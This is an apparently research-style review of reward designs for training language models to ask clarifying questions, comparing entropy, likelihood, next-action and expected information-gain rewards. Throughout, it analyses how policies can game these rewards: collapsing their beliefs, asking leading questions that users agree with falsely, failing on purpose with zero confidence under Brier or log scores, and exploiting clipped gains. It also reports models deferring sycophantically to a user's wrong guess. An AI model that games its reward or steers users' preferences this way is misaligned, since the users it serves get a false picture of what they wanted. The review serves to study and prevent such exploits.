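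Research on eyewitnesses suggests that a false presupposition in a question can change what people later report. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed 150 students a film of a car accident and asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, though the film showed no barn. A week later, 17% of those students said they had seen one, compared with 3% of the students whose question had not mentioned it. William Swann and colleagues reported in 1982 that people who overheard leading questions treated the questions themselves as evidence about the person answering. A language model's belief can similarly shift when it reads "You mean A, right?"

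These figures do not carry over directly to users of an assistant. Survey respondents have little at stake, and the eyewitnesses were recalling a short film. Someone cancelling a subscription usually knows whether they want to keep watching until the end of the month, and will probably say so. But they may never have considered whether the company should keep their account, so a suggestion could decide it for them. Their yes would then be sincere, and the estimator would be right to believe it, but the policy would have shaped the preference it was supposed to discover. Methods that treat the user's intent as fixed before the conversation begins cannot represent this.

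Language models do not reliably reproduce acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Braun tested five models on nine classification tasks using legal texts in English, German and Polish, wording each question five ways, from a neutral choice between two labels to "Do you disagree that…?" In English, replacing the neutral choice with a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then means agreement. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

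Braun also found that, in English, all five models answered yes more often to "Don't you agree that…?" than to the plain yes-or-no question, by 5 to 16 percentage points. This evidence for an effect of leading wording is only suggestive, because a yes to a negated question can be ambiguous, Braun tested one prompt per wording, and the models were classifying texts rather than playing customers with wishes of their own. Still, it means that a simulated user may agree more or less readily than a real one, which matters when developers choose who answers during training.

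### When it makes sense to test a favourite guess

A policy that stopped asking for confirmation would do worse, because checking the most likely intent is sometimes the best question. With an honest user, asking whether the intent is C is most informative when C has a probability of 50%, where the answer is worth one bit. Suppose the policy assigns 70% to C and 10% to each of the other three intents. Asking "Is it C?" is worth 0.88 bits, while asking about the end date or the account is worth 0.72 bits, because each of those questions splits the probability 80% to 20%.

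A small amount of false agreement removes this advantage. At a false agreement rate of 10%, the confirmation question is worth 0.70 bits, slightly less than the two neutral questions if users answer those truthfully. At 60%, it is worth 0.24 bits.

Asking for confirmation can be worthwhile even when it provides almost no information. If the policy is 97% sure that the user wants the account deleted, asking gains 0.19 bits on average. But deletion may be irreversible, and a one-turn question protects the 3% of users who did not want it. An entropy reward undervalues this check because it measures only the information gained, not the harm a mistake would do. The question still has to make it easy to say no, by stating what will happen and offering the alternative.

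Psychologists who study hypothesis testing make a similar distinction. In a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason, 29 participants learned that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule and tried to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "each number is two more than the last" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, but the triple fits both rules, so the answer doesn't show which is right. Only six participants announced the correct rule on their first attempt. For every triple that fitted their current guess, they had proposed 1.79 that contradicted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

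Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that positive testing, or choosing examples that fit one's guess, need not be a bias. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a fitting example can refute the guess. Someone who suspects "increasing order" when the rule is "each number is two more than the last" may propose 1, 2, 3 and get a no. A question is informative if the rival hypotheses predict different replies. "Is it A?" is informative with an honest user, who says yes under one intent and no under the other three. As false agreement rises, the replies under the four intents become more alike. At 100%, the policy gets a yes under every intent, just as the participant who proposed 8, 10, 12 would have gotten a yes whether or not their guess was right.

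### How language models choose what to ask

Models favour their own guesses even when nobody rewards them for it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Wason's task for eleven language models. Each game began with a triple that fitted four plausible rules, including the hidden one. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its guess and proposed a triple, and the program correctly reported whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. With the basic instructions, every model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find the hidden rule more often.

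Telling the models to test opposites of their examples, or to look for two complementary rules at once, raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six that reason step by step before replying. Results for the other five were mixed. Training can also reduce the habit of seeking confirmation. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned two models on proposals written under the instruction to test opposites, and both improved on the number game and on a second task, working out which objects switch on a machine.

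The ratio doesn't fully explain success, though. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B succeeded more often (41% against 33%) even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues also chose mostly broad hidden rules, the case where Klayman and Ha's objection applies least and positive testing is least useful. The result still matters for clarification, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces sometimes, and these results suggest that an untrained policy will ask many questions that test the answer it already favours.

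Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied models that answer questions by searching a small set of documents about invented people and events. In their test of confirmation bias, three documents supported the correct answer and three supported a wrong one. Some prompts contained only the question, while others added a wrong guess from the user: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Six of the nine models they could analyse lost between 15 and 44 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the wrong guess. The other three, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, showed no detectable loss.

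The control conditions weaken the case that this is confirmation bias. A correct guess from the user raised accuracy by up to 30.5 points, and the increase was statistically detectable for seven of the nine models. When the model had to state its own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only detectable change was an improvement. So the harm came with a wrong guess from the user. Xiao and Yu note that the effect of a user's guess could equally reflect trust in the user or sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says. The weak effect of self-generated hypotheses also doesn't show that models readily give up their own guesses, because the names were invented and a model that had not yet searched had little basis for guessing any particular one. In a leading question the guess is the policy's own, so the number game is more relevant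 evidence.

The search traces show how naming an answer can produce support for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna included the wrong name in 14% of its queries when the user had not mentioned it and in 79% when the user had. The search tool ranks documents by matching words, so it mostly returned documents that supported the name. The share of runs that retrieved any document supporting the correct answer fell from 76% to 20.5%. Like an acquiescent user, a keyword search tends to confirm the name it is given, so an entropy reward for searching could also reward leading queries. Xiao and Yu point out that the traces cannot show whether the model preferred supporting evidence or merely repeated the user's words.

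Instructing the models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised Luna's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents more often. When the prompt contained the wrong guess, MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in about 45% of the runs in which it had opened a document supporting the right one. A model can therefore receive a reply that contradicts its belief and still not correct that belief.

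### A reward that accepts any answer as final

The reward of Sun and colleagues for questions about scientific diagrams avoids belief collapse but remains open to leading questions. After each reply, a language model works out which attributes of the diagram, such as layout or colours, the reply has settled. The reward code then puts all the probability for those attributes on the stated values, so their entropy drops to zero, and the reward for the turn is the sum of the entropies they had before:

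reward = Σ H(Vᵢ), summed over the settled attributes Vᵢ.

The policy cannot inflate this reward by becoming more confident, because the formula doesn't include the policy's confidence. The formula also leaves out the wording of the question, the value the user gave, and any chance that the answer is wrong. "What layout would you like?" and "You'd like a flowchart, right?" therefore earn the same reward if the reply settles the layout. If the user answers the second question with only "yes", the value must come from the question, so the policy wrote everything that enters the belief.

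The sum also rewards packing several suggestions into one question. The subscription example has two attributes, the end date and the account, worth 1 bit each. "You'd like to stop today and delete your account, right?" earns 2 bits if the user says yes. A bare no settles neither attribute and earns nothing. With honest users, the question earns 0.5 bits on average, half as much as a neutral question about one attribute. With 60% false agreement, it earns 1.4 bits. Each added attribute raises the reward for a yes but makes the whole suggestion less likely to be right.

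Once the entropy of an attribute is zero, further questions about it bring no reward. The policy therefore has no incentive to check a doubtful yes, and it gets no reward if the user later corrects one. Sun and colleagues see the certainty as a safeguard. They concede that their method wrongly treats attributes as independent, which may lead to redundant confirmation questions. They argue that this only reduces efficiency and doesn't cause the system to misunderstand the user, because explicit feedback fixes the value. That argument is sound when the user volunteers the value, but when the user has only agreed to a suggestion, it assumes without evidence that the agreement is accurate.

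Their robustness tests do not cover false agreement. They trained one policy on replies from a vague simulated user and another on replies padded with irrelevant information, and both achieved nearly as much measured gain as the standard policy (117.1 and 115.8 bits, compared with 120.5). They conclude that the reward is naturally immune to noise, because irrelevant information does not reduce the entropy of any attribute. That is true of irrelevant remarks, but a wrong answer about a relevant attribute reduces that attribute's entropy to zero and earns full reward.

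They also tested the system with ten people, who described a reference image they could see. These participants could compare any suggestion with the image, so they had little reason to agree with a wrong one. Their conversations had slightly higher measured gain than those with the simulated user (126.4 bits against 120.5), but the finished diagrams scored about the same (0.75 against 0.76).

Two features of the training make the exploit less likely in this system. The simulated user answers from the true specification, so a wrong suggestion should not get a yes. The main policy also learned from a fixed set of questions that other models had written, so it could not try new ones and discover that they earned high rewards. The paper prints entropy rewards for one group of candidate questions, about diagram design, and none of them is leading. Their rewards do show how unstable the ranking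 of wordings can be. Five paraphrases of "What is the primary scientific concept this diagram aims to illustrate?" earned between 6.78 and 16.83 bits, depending on what the reply happened to settle.

### Evidence from training runs

As of October 2026, no published training run appears to isolate leading questions as a behaviour that a policy learned because it was rewarded, though published checks have covered closely related topics. The case for the exploit is based on the arithmetic above, the human studies, and the tendency of untrained models to test the hypotheses they already favour.

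Kong and colleagues, whose method rewards questions whose replies change the policy's next action, checked whether it allows the opposite exploit, in which a policy asks broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?", collects long replies and earns a reward without learning anything relevant. They compared these broad questions with targeted ones, which ask for at least one field the task requires, such as an order number, and matched the replies for length. This comparison would not catch a leading question such as "Your order number is 4417, right?", which would probably count as targeted because it concerns a required field.

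Deng and colleagues warn that their policy tends to game the reward when the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to generic questions. They use a stricter simulator that gives information only when a question is specific and relevant, but this rule doesn't exclude confirmation questions, which are both.

*SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI system for research interviews, audits leading questions, defined as those that steer a participant by introducing new content, presupposing something or implicitly judging an answer. A 14-billion-parameter model rated each question from a user study of two interviewing systems, and it gave the lowest rating to two questions from one system and three from the other. Leading questions were rare in both systems, at least according to this one small model. The audit covered finished systems, so it does not show how often they asked such questions before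 training or whether a reward changed the rate.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that the exploit does not occur, because the simulated users in these experiments generally know the true intent and are told to answer accordingly. With such a user, "You mean A, right?" earns no more than "Do you want A?", and less than a question that splits the intents evenly. Training therefore favors neither wording of the question about A, so a policy that has learned to ask leading questions would keep asking them when it talks to people who agree too easily.

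## Choosing what the reward measures

The entropy drop rewards certainty of any kind because its formula does not include the user's true intent. This also lets a developer compute the reward without knowing what the user wanted. There are three published alternatives. The likelihood gain uses the true intent, the reward of Kong and colleagues uses the policy's next action, and the expected gain averages over every reply the user could have given. Each can still be gamed in a different way.

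### Paying for probability on the true intent

The likelihood gain of an exchange is

log₂ P(i* | conversation after the exchange) − log₂ P(i* | conversation before it),

where i* is the true intent. The collapse onto A, for which the entropy drop paid 1.76 bits, costs a policy 4.64 bits under this formula when the user wants C.

Leading questions also lose reward on average. Suppose that after a yes, the estimator puts 97% on A and 1% on each of the other three intents. (If it took every yes as proof, each false yes would score minus infinity.) Of 100 users asked "You mean A, right?", the 25 who want A add 1.96 bits each, the 45 who agree falsely subtract 4.64 bits each, and the 30 who say no add 0.42 bits each. The average reward is −1.48 bits, even though entropy falls by an average of 1.36 bits in the same conversations.

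Auzina and colleagues checked whether this quantity identifies useful questions before they trained on it. At each turn of Twenty Questions, they sampled eight candidate questions, simulated the answer to each and kept the question with the largest likelihood gain. Success rose at all three model sizes, which ranged from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Choosing questions this way requires knowing the secret word, so the method can't be used in a real game, but the result is decent evidence that the quantity is worth training on.

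The formula requires the true intent, so it only works with training data that includes it. Auzina and colleagues add that when a task has several good solutions, scoring against a single reference may make the model's outputs less varied.

A subtler gap concerns the mix of users in training. Suppose nine in ten of them want A, and the policy starts each conversation at 25% on every intent. If it jumps to 97% on A after any exchange whatever, it earns on average

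0.9 × 1.96 − 0.1 × 4.64 = 1.30 bits,

which beats the neutral question's 1 bit. The policy has learned something true about the training population and nothing about the user it is talking to. Starting the belief from the population's frequencies, as Sun and colleagues did with their diagrams, removes this particular bonus.

### Where the comparison starts

A gain is a difference, so the reward's designer has to choose a baseline to compare with the model's belief after the reply. Deng and colleagues use the model's belief before the question, while Li and colleagues use its belief when the question is kept and only the reply is blanked out.

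Suppose the estimator gives the user's true intent a probability of 25% before the question. The question happens to name that intent, so reading it raises the estimate to 60%, and the user's reply raises it to 90%. Deng and colleagues measure the gain from before the question, so the policy earns log₂(0.90/0.25) = 1.85 bits. Li and colleagues measure it from after the question, so the policy earns log₂(0.90/0.60) = 0.58 bits. The 1.26-bit difference is credit for the question's own wording, which gave the policy no information about the user.

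Blanking only the reply has a weakness in the other direction, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose the question names a wrong intent, and reading it lowers the estimator's probability for the true intent from 25% to 10%. The user objects, and the probability rises to 90%. Measured from just after the question, the gain is log₂(0.90/0.10) = 3.17 bits. Measured from before the exchange, it is 1.85 bits. The policy gets the extra 1.32 bits for creating a confusion that the user then had to clear up. Rewarding the smaller of the two gains would give 0.58 bits in the first case and 1.85 in the second. This looks like a simple fix, though none of the methods here uses it.

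Deng and colleagues offer a plot as evidence that their policy learned to elicit information. Over training, the log probability of the goal without the exchange fluctuated but stayed roughly level, while the log probability with the exchange rose further above it. This is evidence against the policy having simply grown more confident about everything. But the plot can't show whether the question or the reply raised the log probability, because the exchange was only included or left out as a whole.

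They also tried dropping the "before" term and rewarding only the log probability of the goal after the exchange. The average success rate was then 12.8%, compared with 17.8% for the full reward and 15.4% with no clarifying model. They conclude that likelihood alone does not encourage informative questions.

The result is hard to reconcile with their formulas. The "before" term is the same for every candidate in a group, so it cancels from the advantages, as a starting entropy measured before the policy writes anything does. The two rewards could differ in how they treat a decision not to ask, which earns exactly zero under the full formula. If the ablated reward also gave zero for not asking, no question could earn more, since log probabilities are never positive. But the ablated model asked more often than the full one, 2.4 times per task against 1.3. Chance may explain much of the gap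 in results, which is widest on the airline tasks, where it amounts to about four tasks out of 50. Li and colleagues' starting point does not cancel when the group mean is subtracted, because it differs from question to question.

Neither formula alone gives much guidance on whether to ask. Deng and colleagues rely on the score of zero for not asking, arguing that a needless question adds distracting text and so tends to score below zero. Li and colleagues add a separate bonus at the end of the conversation, using labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The policy gets +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and −0.3 for failing to. On a clear request, it gets −0.3 for asking and nothing for answering straight away. After training, their 7-billion-parameter model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Shifts in belief can't inflate this bonus, but any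 question at all earns it when the request is ambiguous, so it has to be used together with the gain term.

### What to do when the belief falls

Likelihood gains can be negative, and large negative values make training unstable. Auzina and colleagues therefore count every fall in belief as zero. Their reward for a turn is

(reward for winning the game) + λ × max(likelihood gain, 0) + (penalties),

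where λ sets the weight of the gain and the penalties cover bad formatting, repeated questions and long games.

With this reward, their 1.7-billion-parameter model found the secret word in 24.8% of test games, against 16.5% with standard GRPO and 10.0% before reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 13.3% to the 33.7% mentioned earlier. Elsewhere in the paper it scores 35.7% against the same simulated user, so differences of a couple of points mean little. The comparison with standard GRPO also changes both the reward and the way credit is assigned, since standard GRPO gives every turn the same advantage and their method computes one per turn. In the smaller model, belief in the right word rose no faster after training than before, although the success rate more than doubled. At least at that size, the improvement may come more from per-turn credit than from more informative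 questions.

In one comparison, clipping the gain worked better than four alternatives. Keeping only rises and then rescaling them came close. Leaving the gain unchanged, passing it through an S-shaped function, and scoring it with a lagged copy of the policy all trained noticeably worse. The proposed explanation is that large negative values outweighed the reward for winning.

Another reason for clipping may be that it avoids penalizing the policy for errors made by the estimator or the simulated user. If each intent determines the answer and the user answers truthfully, correct reasoning never lowers the probability of the true intent, because that intent always predicts the reply at least as well as the candidates do on average. In Twenty Questions, then, most falls in that probability come from the estimator's mistakes or from a wrong answer by the simulated user.

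It also removes most of the protection against collapse. The policy that always settles on A gains 1.96 bits from one user in four, and its losses on the other three now count as zero, so its average rises from −2.99 bits to +0.49. That is more than the policy gets for saying nothing, though still less than it gets for the neutral question. If the favoured intent starts with probability q, the average can't exceed q log₂(1/q), which is at most about 0.53 bits.

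Clipping also creates the loophole already described for the entropy drop. Each time the probability of the truth falls from 50% to 25% and returns to 50%, the policy receives one bit of reward, although the unclipped gains sum to zero.

Auzina and colleagues' method reduces this problem because it credits the gain at each turn only to the words of that turn. The question that lowers the belief earns nothing, and only the recovery is reinforced. Adding up clipped gains over a whole conversation would also reward the question that lowered the belief. The model does not appear to have been stalling in their training runs either, since the number of questions per game and the share of repeated questions both dropped faster than under standard GRPO.

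Li and colleagues clip less severely, limiting each gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats, or −0.72 and 2.89 bits. Under those limits, the policy that always settles on A averages −0.05 bits, almost breaking even. A two-bit loss followed by a two-bit recovery nets 1.28 bits, but their conversations allow at most three questions, so a policy has little room to repeat the cycle.

The weight λ matters as much as the clip. Auzina and colleagues got their best validation results at 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above. A likelihood gain has no upper limit, but the reward for winning does. If a reply raises the probability of the right word from 0.1% to 50%, the gain is 6.2 in natural-log units, which adds 0.62 to the reward at a weight of 0.1 and 3.1 at 0.5. If a win earns 1, that one question is worth about three wins at the larger weight.

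### Paying for a change in the next action

Kong and colleagues avoid the need for a known intent. Their reward compares how probable the policy's next action is with the user's reply in the conversation and with a placeholder, "No information found", in its place:

log π(next action | history, reply) − log π(next action | history, placeholder),

averaged over the words of the action. A reply that changes what the policy does earns a positive score. The question stays in both versions, so its wording earns nothing directly.

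The reward therefore rises with any influence the reply has on the policy, whether or not it is helpful. A false yes gets a high reward if it leads the policy to delete an account. Repeating the reply also raises the reward. If the policy asks for the user's favourite film and opens its next message with the title, those words are far more probable with the reply than without it. Kong and colleagues report that high scores fall mainly on turns relevant to the task, which suggests that their models did not produce much chatter of this kind.

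There is a proof that the reward equals, on average, the mutual information between the reply and the next action. But the proof compares the policy's behaviour after a reply with its average behaviour over all possible replies, while the reward compares it with the policy's behaviour after the placeholder "No information found". The average reward is therefore the mutual information plus the divergence between the policy's average behaviour and its behaviour after the placeholder. Belief collapse earns exactly this divergence. A policy that picks A with 97% probability after any real reply has zero mutual information, because the reply makes no difference. If it still spreads its choice evenly after the placeholder, it earns 1.76 bits. If it treats the placeholder like any other reply and collapses there too, it earns nothing.

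How the method combines this reward with task success also matters to an auditor. A gate gives the information reward its greatest weight when every conversation in a group succeeds or every one fails, and reduces that weight towards zero as outcomes spread out. This is sensible for learning, because GRPO otherwise gets no signal from groups with uniform outcomes. But it also means that the information reward has the most influence when differences in task success provide no check on it. The paper reports results 14% to 16% better than GRPO-based methods, so on its benchmarks the benefit outweighed this risk.

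### Averaging over the replies a user could give

Unlike the three rewards above, the mutual information H(R) − H(R | I) does not depend on which reply arrives. A developer who has a list of possible intents and a model of how a user with each intent would answer can compute it directly and use it as the reward. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) did this for Twenty Questions with a list of 200 animals. GPT-5 estimated the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each question and animal.

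Averaging over the possible replies removes luck from the reward. An honest answer to "Is it A?" brings either 2 bits or 0.42, so a reward based on the actual reply will sometimes rank this guess above the neutral question, although the guess is worse on average. Its expected gain is 0.81 bits whichever reply comes. Expected gain is never negative, so it needs no clipping and avoids the loophole where a model earns reward when its belief falls and then recovers.

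Kriz and colleagues trained two versions of a small Gemma 4 model that differed only in this respect. The realised version was rewarded for the gain from the reply that arrived, which is the likelihood gain under their separate estimator. On animals kept out of the training games, the expected version gained 0.330 nats per question and solved 43.3% of games, against 0.290 nats and 34.0% for the realised version. The expected version also did better on both measures for secret plants and countries. With celebrities, the realised version did better, solving 23.3% of games against 17.3%.

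Each of these rates comes from 150 games and a single training run per version. The lead on animals is 14 games (65 solved against 51), which is less than twice the standard error. The reversal on celebrities is 35 against 26, which is weaker evidence still. Kriz and colleagues call the pattern consistent with lower variance but don't claim that variance is the whole cause. Their two rewards differ in another way, because the secret always came from 100 of the listed animals while the belief covered all 200. I take the result as mild support for averaging, which the theory already favours.

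The expected gain also does not depend on the user's actual reply, which matters more for preventing gaming because a user who agrees too readily cannot raise the score. Even if the estimator wrongly assumes that everyone answers honestly, "You mean A, right?" is worth 0.81 bits, less than the neutral question. The entropy drop failed because it combined beliefs that assumed honest users with replies from users who were not being accurate, whereas the expected gain uses one model for both beliefs and replies. The policy's confidence does not affect the score either, provided that something else supplies the reply model. If the policy supplies it, collapse can return in another form. For example, a policy that became certain how each celebrity would answer the question about thrash and death metal would value that question at 0.89 bits instead of 0.01.

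The drawback is that the reward ignores what the policy does with the answer. A policy that asks excellent questions and disregards every reply scores as well as one that uses the replies, so the policy has to learn to use them from the reward for completing the task.

All per-question rewards also undervalue questions that mainly help in choosing later ones. Kriz and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial diagnosis game that has 32 diseases and three blocks of eight tests. Only one block is informative for a given patient. A further test shows which block that is, but it reveals nothing about the disease and so gets no reward by itself. They trained one 0.6-billion-parameter model on the gain from the next test alone and another on the gain from the next two. After five tests, an exact Bayesian decoder could identify the disease in 30.2% of cases for the first model and 75.0% for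 the second, which had learned to start with the test that shows the block. Looking further ahead brought only small improvements in Twenty Questions, where few questions work like this. A cancellation assistant has a mild version of the problem. Knowing whether the subscription is monthly or annual reveals little about what the user wants, but it may determine which later questions make sense.

### Why a proper scoring rule is not enough

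Making honesty about uncertainty the best strategy might solve the problem. Proper scoring rules, a tool from statistics, score a stated probability so that the expected score is best when the probability matches the true frequency. The log probability of what happened is one such rule, which is why the likelihood gain penalises collapse. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

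The guarantee covers only the probability a model states, not its choice of what to state a probability about. Suppose a model answers a question, states its confidence and receives the negative Brier score as its reward. If it has a chance p of being right and reports p, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at p = 0.5. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of zero, its reward is 0, the maximum.

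A model rewarded only by the Brier score or the log score might answer "Unknown" with confidence 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems and on questions about supplied documents. When either score was the only reward, accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets.

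Adding a reward for being right helps if it is large enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, pay 1 for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. An honest model then expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which always rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and an honest confidence. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 62.1% of document questions correctly, against 63.0% for one rewarded for correctness alone. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six datasets it had not trained on, the errors were 0.21 and 0.46, an improvement that still leaves a lot of miscalibration.

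With the Brier term doubled, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A model that expects to fail more often than not therefore does better by failing on purpose. The log score creates the same incentive at low p, whatever its weight, because its penalty has no limit. At full weight, failing on purpose is the better choice when p is below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues also found this kind of selective hacking. The table shows accuracy on document questions after they removed some of the documents.

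| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. But whether a model finds the exploit varies. The doubled Brier reward lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on one set of maths problems but to almost zero on another. Rewards that passed the mathematical test for safety mostly kept accuracy close to the level of correctness-only training. One of them trained badly despite having the right optimum. The model trained with it scored 33.1% on the easy problems of the harder maths set, compared with 53.1% under correctness-only training.

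Rewards for clarification have the same weakness whenever the policy chooses what the reward scores. Suppose a developer wants the policy to understand its users and rewards it for predicting each reply, using the log score. The policy then earns the most reward by asking questions with predictable replies, such as "Are you sure you want to cancel?", to which everyone in the subscription example says yes. The likelihood gain is safer because the true intent comes from the training data, so the policy cannot swap it for an easier one.

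Adding a success reward to an entropy reward makes the neutral question earn more than the leading one only if the entropy reward's weight is low enough. Suppose the policy asks one question and then acts, earning 1 for success and λ for each bit of entropy it removes. After the neutral question, two intents remain and the policy succeeds half the time. After the leading question, it succeeds with 25 of the 70 users who say yes and 10 of the 30 who say no, or 35% overall. The leading question lowers expected success by 0.15 but removes 0.36 more bits, so it earns more total reward whenever λ exceeds the break-even weight of about 0.42.

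### Three exchanges under each formula

The table below scores three exchanges in bits, averaged over users who are equally likely to want each of the four intents. In the first, the policy asks the neutral question about the end date. In the second, it asks "Are you sure you want to cancel?", every user says yes, and its belief collapses to 97% on A. In the third, it asks "You mean A, right?" and 60% of the users who want something else agree. A yes moves the belief to 97% on A, and the wording of the question itself has no effect on it. For the next-action reward, the policy acts immediately on an intent drawn from its belief. An estimator separate from the policy computes the expected gain. The last expected-gain row assumes the correct rate of false agreement, so it also equals the real gain.

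| Reward | Neutral question | Collapse after an empty question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy drop | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.36 |
| Likelihood gain | 1.00 | −2.99 | −1.48 |
| Likelihood gain, falls counted as zero | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Change in next action | 1.00 | 0 or 1.76, depending on the placeholder | 1.36 |
| Expected gain, assuming honest users | 1.00 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Expected gain, assuming 60% false agreement | 1.00 | 0 | 0.15 |

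## Choosing who measures the belief

The entropy drop, the likelihood gain and the expected gain all depend on probabilities from a belief estimator. The estimator can be the policy itself, a copy of it, another model or an exact calculation. The table orders these options from least to most independent of the policy.

| Belief estimator | Does it change as the policy trains? | Extra cost | How a policy can still collapse or steer the belief |
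|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | At every update | Only the scoring | Every route to belief collapse |
| Lagged copy | At every refresh | A second set of weights | The same routes, more slowly |
| Frozen copy | No | A second set of weights | Text that the copy overrates |
| Separate judge | No | A second model, often a larger one | Text that the judge overrates |
| Exact calculation | No | A full list of intents and a model of how users answer | None, if the list and the model are right |

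Using an estimator independent of the policy protects mainly against belief collapse. Leading questions can still bias even a fully independent estimator if it treats a yes as reliable evidence.

### The case for letting the policy measure itself

A question is useful if its answer tells the asker something new, so it is natural to measure the policy's own belief. Deng and colleagues therefore use one network both to ask and to score.

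Suppose that 95% of the people who cancel a subscription want to keep their account. The policy has learned this during training, but a frozen copy of the starting model still gives each of the four intents a probability of 25%. Asking about the account now gives the policy only 0.29 bits on average, because it can nearly always predict the answer. Calculated from the frozen copy's probabilities, the question is still worth 1 bit, the same as the question about the end date, which does give the policy 1 bit. Training against the frozen copy would therefore keep rewarding a question that has become almost useless.

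An estimator that has more information than the policy makes the opposite mistake. If a large judge already puts all its probability on the company selling only monthly plans, it assigns no value to asking about the plan, even though a smaller policy may need the answer. The judge may also give credit for a reply that the policy cannot interpret.

Self-measurement has also worked in practice. Deng et al. and Kong et al. both measure the belief with the policy being trained, and both report more task success than without their rewards. A self-measured likelihood gain leaves less room for gaming than a self-measured entropy drop, but it still rises if the policy starts giving the true intent less probability at the baseline, for instance when the reply is missing.

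### Lagged and frozen copies

A lagged copy is an earlier version of the policy that the training code replaces at intervals. The estimator is fixed between replacements, so an update cannot change the belief that scores the next batch. But each new copy includes whatever the policy has learned, including any overconfidence. If training lasts 300 updates and the code replaces the copy every 50, this happens five times. A lag therefore slows drift without stopping it, while keeping the estimator roughly up to date with what the policy knows. The little evidence on this compromise is unfavourable. When Auzina and colleagues tried a lagged copy as the estimator, training went noticeably worse than with the current policy.

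A frozen copy's weights do not drift. Li and colleagues tested this option by training their 7-billion-parameter model on the financial questions twice with the same settings, changing only the model that computed the likelihood gain. The table also includes a third run with no gain reward.

| Model that scores the gain | F1 | F1 after a clarification | Ambiguous requests clarified | Clear requests questioned |
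|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Current policy | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23% | 10% |
| None (no gain reward) | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |

In this test, the self-scored run did worse than the run with no gain reward. Changing the scorer also had a large effect compared with other settings. Raising or lowering the weight of the ambiguity bonus reduced F1 by about 0.09, half as much as changing the scorer did. The self-scored run may have done worse partly because the method rescales the gains within each group to a standard spread, so noise in a self-scored gain enters the update at full strength.

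However, the test does not show a policy gaming its reward. A policy that has found an exploit should collect more and more reward while its answers get worse. Here the mean training reward barely rose, from 0.47 over the first 100 updates to 0.53 over the last 100, compared with a rise from 0.62 to 0.78 for the frozen copy. This looks like the result of a worse training signal, not an exploit. The mean reward also combines the gain with answer quality and the ambiguity bonus, so it can't show whether the gain rose. Each run used a single random seed. And because the likelihood gain refers to the correct answer, the experiment doesn't test a self-measured entropy reward, which should be the most vulnerable combination.

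The frozen copy did not have to be good at the task. Before reinforcement learning, the policy never asked a question and scored 0.581. The paper's notation suggests that the frozen copy was this starting model. If so, its probabilities were good enough to train a policy that scored 0.795.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, froze their belief estimator expressly to prevent reward hacking. Their policy marks exam answers. After each step of its reasoning, the code appends the opening of a final verdict and reads the probability of each possible mark. From these it computes the expected mark m̂ₖ and penalises the policy when this strays too far from the examiner's mark m*:

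penalty = (1 / MT) Σₖ max(0, |m̂ₖ − m*| − β),

where M is the maximum mark, T is the number of steps and β is a tolerance that leaves room for exploration. Take a four-mark answer that deserves full marks, and a tolerance of half a mark. If the expected mark after three steps is 2.0, then 3.5, then 3.8, only the first step exceeds the tolerance, by 1.5 marks, and the penalty is 1.5 / 12 = 0.125.

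The frozen model is the checkpoint from an earlier, supervised phase of training. Wu and colleagues report that the policy diverged little from this checkpoint afterwards, which makes it less likely that the frozen estimator stopped describing the policy's belief. But it also means the run was a weak test of how a frozen estimator performs when the policy changes more. On a public benchmark, average agreement with examiners (a kappa score, where 1 is perfect) was 0.727 for the untrained model, 0.781 after the supervised phase and 0.794 after reinforcement learning. These figures compare whole training phases, so they do not isolate the effect of freezing. The expected mark also hides uncertainty, because a belief split evenly between 0 and 4 has an expected mark of 2 and incurs no penalty when the true mark is 2.

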